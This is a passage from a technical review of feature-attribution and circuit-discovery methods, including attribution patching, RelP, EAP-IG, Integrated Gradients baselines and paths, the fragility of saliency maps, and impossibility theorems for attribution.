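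That was the only one of the 20 most important heads missing from attribution patching's top 20. The correction also barely changed the overall ranking of the heads, which had a correlation of 0.568 with the true ranking before and 0.567 after. Attribution patching is therefore good for making a shortlist, as long as researchers don't treat a low score as proof that a component is unimportant.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter before exact patching. They identify two kinds of failure that produce false negatives and design a variant, AtP*, to reduce both. They also give a method for bounding the probability that the filter has missed something important. Zhang and Wang instead flag a component's estimate as unreliable when the second-order term is large compared with the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates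 that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct.

### Challengers

The best-supported alternative is RelP, which applies the repairs that helped Gradient × Input on prompts to attribution patching. It treats attention weights and the divisors in normalisation layers as constants, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations. It then multiplies the modified gradient by the change in activation, so it still needs only one backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with activation patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, and found it more accurate than attribution patching, particularly for MLP outputs and for the running vector that residual connections carry from layer to layer.

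Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used RelP in place of Integrated Gradients, which they describe as the usual choice for tracing circuits. They tested Llama-3.1 on subject-verb agreement, with pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". RelP did better in almost every setting and needed one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needed ten. About 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP were enough to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour, and removing them nearly eliminated it. They also report that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. They developed RelP at the same time as its other inventors, so this isn't an independent test.

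Their results also show that circuit size depends heavily on the choice of component. With Integrated Gradients, circuits made of neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers that the MLPs output. A researcher whose circuit is too large to manage may therefore gain more by changing the type of component than by changing the attribution method.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe their entries to a competition based on MIB. Their strongest entry averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning, a slower method that uses training to learn which connections to remove. Edge pruning started from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Across three model-task pairs, the combination had an average performance score of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs alone, and both had a distance score of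 0.03. This is a modest gain for a method that needs 1,000 training steps for each task.

In Zhang and Wang's reruns on MIB, the five-step second-order correction also beat both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on both scores in five of the six model-task pairs, all but Gemma-2 on IOI. But a method that finds good circuits doesn't necessarily estimate the effects of single components accurately. Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, which changes the gradient of the softmax and aims to find good circuits. Its estimates for single heads were significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

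EAP-IG remains a common choice for new work. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, uses it to choose which connections to modify when editing a model's knowledge, because exact patching takes too much computation and a single gradient can saturate. *Beyond Patching* (2026) objects that both EAP and EAP-IG require a second prompt aligned with the first. It is easy to pair "The parents" with "The parent", but a page of ordinary text may have no natural counterpart. Arora and colleagues use zero activations as the reference in such cases.

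### Can the circuit scores be trusted?

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the circuits EAP-IG identified were unstable when the prompts or the method's settings changed. It would be sensible to repeat the search with different prompts and keep only the connections that recur.

The scores for judging circuits are imperfect too. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits that EAP, EAP-IG and two other methods had found for four tasks. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked on new prompts how well it reproduced the model's behaviour, which for three of the tasks meant giving the same answers. In 13.2 to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced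 the model's behaviour less well.

This is partly because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit can then score well because it works on the changed inputs, even if it doesn't match what the model normally does. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected reversals disappeared.

The score's reliability also depends on the replacements. Among circuits that the researchers had edited by hand for the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the 4.4% of pairs, the higher-scoring circuit was only 1.21 percentage points worse on average. MIB uses replacements from other prompts, so large differences on it, such as those between EAP and a random ranking, are probably real. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02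 in distance, however, is weak evidence that one method finds better circuits than another.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns many thousands of directions and rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few of them. They call these directions features, and hope that each one represents a recognisable concept. Attribution methods can score features the same way they score heads or neurons.

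Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) got discouraging results in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive, using 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small. They explained the classifier with three attribution methods, then increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table shows the rank correlations between the average attributions and these changes.

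| Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The correlations for size are weak, and the one for Gradient × Input isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the methods predicted direction. The three sets of attributions correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

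However, the attributions explained the classifier, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's own output. GPT-2 may not use a feature the way the classifier does, so an attribution that described the classifier perfectly could still fail this test. Averaging the scores across sentences may also have removed their direction. If the reference is a typical activation, a feature is above it in some sentences and below it in others, so its signed scores tend to cancel. In a version of the experiment with a linear classifier, the classifier's weights, which need no averaging, correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

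Zhang and Wang explained the model's own output instead and got almost the opposite result. They applied attribution patching to about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 on IOI, and its estimates had a correlation above 0.999 with the effects of exact patching in both layers. A single feature is usually a small part of an activation vector, so patching it makes a small change, for which a first-order estimate should be accurate. The two studies used different tasks and interventions, but the contrast suggests that attribution to these features can work very well when it explains the same output that the researcher intends to change.

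## What goes wrong even when the methods are computed correctly?

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients can mislead people even when every gradient is exact. Any feature that equals its reference value scores zero, however much it matters. Integrated Gradients also picks up noise from the artificial inputs along its path, and both methods' scores can change a lot when the output hardly changes. A theorem also shows that users can't in general infer from Integrated Gradients how a small change to a feature would affect the output.

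### Black objects and black reference images

Because Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a feature at its reference value scores zero whatever its gradient is. With a black reference image, the black parts of a killer whale score zero, even if the network used them to recognise the whale. Gradient × Input likewise gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, even if the network relies on it.

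*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. A patient has a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, and a model correctly rates the patient as high-risk. If the reference input is all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero.

Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that has the same value in the input and the reference input. The usual defence is that the scores explain why the output differs from the output at the reference input, and a feature with the same value in both can't explain any difference. This is a good defence if the user chose the reference input deliberately, but many people use zeros because the software does. Suppose the risk is max(0, 1 − x/70), where x is blood sugar, so it falls from 1 at zero to 0 at 70. For a patient at 0, a reference of 0 gives blood sugar a score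 of 0, but a healthy reference of 100 gives it a score of 1. Someone who wants to know why this patient is at more risk than a healthy one needs the reference of 100.

No single colour solves the problem for images, because the method is blind to whichever colour the user picks. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss four alternatives:

- The valid image furthest from the actual one, pixel by pixel. Every pixel then differs from its reference value, but this image contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent missing information.
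- A blurred copy of the image. This favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred.
- An image of uniform random noise.
- The actual image with Gaussian noise added.

The two random options can still land close to a pixel's actual value by chance. Averaging the scores over many random reference inputs fixes that, and it leads to Expected Gradients, which usually draws its reference inputs from the training data:

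EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each sample uses a random training example x′ and a random point α on the line from x′ to x. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the reference inputs. For the same number of samples, this total is less accurate than with a single reference input, because the samples are spread over many lines instead of one.

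Averaging over baselines doesn't fully remove the blind spot. In a linear model, Expected Gradients gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the training average, so a feature whose value equals that average scores zero. Users also have to choose a baseline distribution instead of a single baseline, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge.

They compared reference inputs by deleting the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a convolutional network had classified correctly. Reference inputs drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them, so the test probably gives higher scores to a reference input that resembles its replacement values. When they deleted a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the reference inputs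 did about the same and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because most objects are near the centre of the photograph. They reached no conclusion about which reference input is best.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested Expected Gradients on a planted feature. They altered handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the label, trained a network that was over 99% accurate, and confirmed that it relied heavily on the corner. Expected Gradients correctly highlighted the corner. An edge detector produced a more natural-looking map of the digit, but that map did not reflect the network's reliance on the corner.

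This fits the high ranks that Expected Gradients got in the LATEC benchmark. However, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background. A background pixel differs from the pixel at the same position in most training images, so the method multiplies any noise in its gradient by a large number. The paper proposes a competing method, so its examples may not be typical.

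### Noise from the path

Even with a sensible reference input, Integrated Gradients evaluates the network at inputs it was never trained on. If the reference is a black image and the input is a photograph, the method evaluates it on dimmed copies of the photograph, which are almost black a tenth of the way along the path and at half brightness midway.

In the examples that Sturmfels and colleagues plot, the output rises steeply near the start of the path and then levels off, so it barely changes along most of the path. The gradients there can still affect the scores. At each small step, the amounts added to the features' scores sum to the change in output, but individual amounts can be large if they cancel. For example, suppose two features each differ from their reference values by 1, and the gradient on a flat stretch is 5 for one and −5 for the other. Over a tenth of the path, the first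 feature's score rises by 0.5 and the second's falls by 0.5, though the output stays the same. Checking completeness doesn't reveal this, because the total is still correct.

Several methods therefore change the path. At each step, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes only the pixels with the smallest partial derivatives, until every pixel has reached its actual value. It leaves the most influential pixels until last, which avoids regions where the gradients are large and erratic. The path can be up to √N times as long as the straight line for N features, or 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of steps doesn't have to grow in proportion, but each step depends on the gradient at the previous one, so a graphics processor can't compute the steps for one image in parallel.

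*IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes the reference input as well. Its method, IG², takes an example from another class, such as a different breed of dog. It then repeatedly adjusts the actual image's pixels to bring the response of the network's second-to-last layer closer to its response to that example. The adjusted images form the path, and the last one is the reference input. Because the adjustments target the pixels that distinguish the two classes, the output falls quickly and little of the path lies in flat regions.

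Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3). Integrated Gradients from zero gives x₁ the full 3 and x₂ nothing, which they consider unintuitive. IG² uses (0, 1) as its reference instead of (0, 0) and gives x₂ some credit. But it isn't clear that giving x₂ no credit is wrong, since setting x₂ to zero leaves the output at 3, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it to 2. As with min(x₁, x₂), reasonable people could divide the credit differently. The IG² reference input is also an artificial image that depends on the network, so it is harder to say what the scores are relative to.

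Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, keep the black reference image but introduce broad shapes before fine detail. They treat each colour channel of the difference between the two images as a matrix Δ and split it with a singular value decomposition:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a pattern formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers, and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how much each pattern contributes. In photographs, the first few patterns usually hold the large shapes and the last ones hold texture and noise. The straight line brings in all the patterns at the same rate, while the spectral path starts with the largest. An overlap setting controls how strictly the path follows this order, and an overlap of 1 gives ordinary Integrated Gradients. The spectral method took 1.21 seconds per image, compared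 with 1.05 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

Kim and colleagues tested all of these methods on three networks (ResNet-18, VGG16 and Inception v3), using photographs of pets, flowers and ImageNet objects. The table shows the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three networks. Higher values are better. Blur Integrated Gradients is an earlier method whose path runs from a blurred copy of the image to the sharp one.

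| Method | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.290 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.416 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.398 | 0.236 | 0.278 |
| IG² | 0.472 | 0.107 | 0.248 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.565 | 0.277 | 0.328 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.569 | 0.286 | 0.365 |

The spectral path beats the straight line in all nine pairs of network and dataset. The margin is wide on ImageNet but only 0.005 on VGG16 with flowers. Integrated Gradients also beats Gradient × Input in all nine pairs. Kim and colleagues have no stake in that comparison, so it is useful evidence that averaging gradients helps on these tests, even though the two methods nearly tied on the Meta-Rank leaderboard.

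Each of these papers tests its own method, and IG² did much worse in one test by another group. Zhuo and Ge report that it beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on insertion and deletion for all four of their real-world datasets. On ImageNet, its insertion score was 0.656 compared with 0.476, and its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.115 compared with 0.205. When a network classified questions by type, the insertion scores were nearly equal, at 0.942 and 0.937. But when Kim and colleagues ran IG² on flower images, it scored less than half as well as Integrated Gradients. They chose its comparison images at random, as an ordinary user could easily do, and a more careful choice might have helped.

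The spectral method needs the same independent check. Its maps are less speckled than the original's, and smoothness alone can improve deletion results. It also came first on all three networks under ROAD, which makes the shape of the mask a less likely explanation. But this doesn't rule it out, since blurring usually improved ROAD results too. Kim and colleagues say their mathematical argument justifies the order of the patterns, not the faithfulness of the scores. In a small trial on text, the method came close to ordinary Integrated Gradients only at a large overlap, where the two paths are almost the same. So far, the evidence supports trying the method on photographs but not using it on language models.

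### Shifting the data

Two models that produce the same outputs can still get different attributions if one model's inputs are shifted by a constant. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) show this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by adjusting the first layer's bias to cancel the shift, which leaves the weights and all the outputs unchanged.

Suppose one laboratory stores images with pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and uses the model F₁ = 2x₁ + x₂. A second laboratory stores the same images with pixels between −1 and 0 and uses F₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3. An image whose first pixel is white and second pixel is black is (1, 0) for the first laboratory and (0, −1) for the second, and both models output 2.

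| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Zero means black in the first laboratory and white in the second, so Gradient × Input credits the white pixel in the first and the black pixel in the second. Integrated Gradients does the same if the reference input is zero. If the reference is black instead, which is (0, 0) for the first model and (−1, −1) for the second, both models get the same scores. Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on handwritten digits, with 98.3% accuracy on either scale.

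They then showed that Integrated Gradients can also fail with a black reference. Instead of adding the same number to every pixel, they added a picture of a checkered box to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it out. Integrated Gradients maps then showed the boxes, even though the boxes had no effect on the network's output. In another experiment, they chose the added picture so that Gradient × Input would produce a drawing of a cat for one particular digit, limiting the change to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. Gradient × Input and both versions of Integrated Gradients then produced a recognisable cat as the explanation for a digit.

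Shifting the reference input along with the data prevents all of these failures. If m is the constant, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′. The second network also behaves at every point of the shifted path exactly as the first does on the original path, so the Integrated Gradients scores are identical for any network and any constant. In the checkered-box experiment, the right reference was a black image with the box added, not a uniformly dark one. The same shift works for Gradient × Input if the user multiplies the gradient by x − x′ instead of x.

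The experiments are evidence mainly against treating zero as a neutral value, and less against gradient attributions themselves. Image software often subtracts the average colour before passing a picture to a network, so zero represents the average colour instead of black, and every Gradient × Input score changes. Choosing a neutral value therefore requires knowing how the data was prepared, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that mistakes would be hard to spot outside images. Anyone can see that a cat in the attribution for a digit is an error, but a similar error in audio might be mistaken for a discovery.

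### Changing the explanation without changing the output

A tiny change to one input can also change the scores, because a function's slope can change sharply while its output barely changes. For example, F(x) = x + 0.01·sin(100x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative varies between 0 and 2. When x rises from 1.005 to 1.037, the output rises by only about 0.03, while Gradient × Input falls from 2.01 to 0.

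Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline is stable here because, with one feature, the score must equal the change in output, which goes from 1.005 to 1.037. With thousands of features, only the sum of the scores is fixed, so individual scores can still jump, as they did for ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

An attacker can alter an image so that its attribution map changes drastically, while people can hardly see the alteration and the network's prediction stays nearly the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou and *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* by Dombrowski and colleagues both showed this in 2019. Dombrowski and colleagues could also make a map match a target they had chosen. They traced the weakness to the curvature of the network's output and made the maps harder to manipulate by replacing each ReLU with a smooth function.

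Other researchers have since proposed attribution methods designed to resist manipulation. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, note that research on this problem has concentrated on gradient methods, and that attributions can be sensitive to changes in the model as well as in the input. They extend this research to methods that remove features, such as occlusion and SHAP. Most of the published attacks are on gradient methods, but that does not show that occlusion or SHAP is safe.

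The risk of manipulated attributions depends on who controls the input. Random noise is much less harmful than a deliberate attack, and all the methods in the climate study by Bommer and colleagues withstood noise well. Scientists explaining their own data have little reason to worry about an attack, but a bank that uses attributions to prove to a regulator that its model is fair has the motive and the means to manipulate them.

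A stable map isn't necessarily a better one. If the network's sensitivity changes between two nearly identical images, a faithful measure of sensitivity should change too. Smoothing the network removes the cause of the instability, but the scores then describe a slightly different network from the one in use.

### What Integrated Gradients can't tell you

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using Integrated Gradients scores to infer whether increasing a feature would raise a model's output can be no better than guessing. For example, a positive score for income may not mean that a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances.

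In each of these four models, a single feature x has a value of 1 and a reference value of 0.

| Model | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input | If x rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 1 | −2 | Output falls |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 | Output stays the same |
| \|2x − 1\| | 0 | 2 | Output rises |

With one feature, completeness forces the Integrated Gradients score to equal F(1) − F(0), so the score depends only on the model's outputs at the two ends of the path. The first three models get the same score, but each behaves differently near x = 1. The fourth gets a score of zero even though it is sensitive to x.

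The theorem generalises this example to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

It also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and its reference value lies outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models includes any behaviour inside that range, continued by straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

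Now take any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule that uses the scores to decide between them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

worst-case specificity ≤ 1 − worst-case sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects a falling model and specificity is the chance that it correctly clears a rising one. Someone who ignored the scores and flipped a coin would get 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

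The proof starts with any model behaviour near the actual value, the region the user is examining, and then sets the slope between that region and the reference value so that the total change in output equals any chosen score. A model that rises near the actual value and one that falls there can therefore have the same score, and no rule based only on the score can distinguish them.

This also limits what a better path can achieve. In a model without interactions, each feature's score is the change in its own function between the two endpoints, whatever the path. The theorem therefore also covers Guided and Spectral Integrated Gradients when they use a fixed reference input. It doesn't directly cover IG², whose reference input depends on the model.

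### Does the theorem cover Gradient × Input?

The theorem doesn't apply to Gradient × Input because the method isn't complete. In the table, its scores distinguish the first three models, and dividing its score by the feature's value recovers the derivative. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is always enough to determine whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

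The plain gradient is a better guide than Gradient × Input to how the output responds to a small change in a feature. Gradient × Input has the opposite sign to the derivative when the feature is negative, and it is zero whenever the feature is zero, whatever the derivative is. Neither method is reliable for larger changes, for example when the output is saturated.

One apparent exception is a ReLU network without biases, where Gradient × Input is complete and equals Integrated Gradients from zero. The theorem still doesn't apply, because the output of such a network changes linearly from zero to the input, so the model's behavior far from the input can't be changed without also changing its behavior nearby. In these networks, Integrated Gradients also reveals the local derivative.

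### Is the worst case typical?

Because a theorem about the worst network doesn't show that ordinary networks behave badly, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often a method would be wrong for a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, complete and linear methods gave a score with the opposite sign to the derivative at least a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the reference inputs average zero, and the error rate can be much lower without that condition.

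They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They tested whether each method could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The experiments didn't include Gradient × Input.

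The results for the first question may make Integrated Gradients look somewhat worse than it is. The experimenters read a high score as a sign that raising the feature would help. Even in a linear model, though, the score is the coefficient times xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so it has the wrong sign for this purpose whenever the feature is below its reference value. The experimenters used two reference inputs. One was the average of the data, which left many features below their reference values. The other was the minimum of every feature, which avoids the problem, and it generally did better. A careful user would first divide the score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. That would help with nearly linear models, but the theorem holds even if users apply corrections like this one.

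The theorem rules out using Integrated Gradients, without further knowledge of the model, to advise an applicant which way to change a feature or to certify that a model ignores a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. That inference isn't safe, because |2x − 1|, which varies with x, also has a score of zero. The theorem doesn't apply to dividing a change in output from the reference input among the features, which is what complete methods are designed to do. Integrated Gradients did this fairly well for the simulated ocean temperatures.

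Making a specific change and running the model again is a better way to find out that change's effect. The applicant's bank can enter a higher income and read off the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs would be enough to detect whether a model responds to a feature, assuming its output can't change faster than its input. For ten watermark pixels that might each vary by 5%, about 20,000 runs would give a more than 90% chance of detecting an output change above 1%, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature would need about five runs, which is less computation than Integrated Gradients usually takes.
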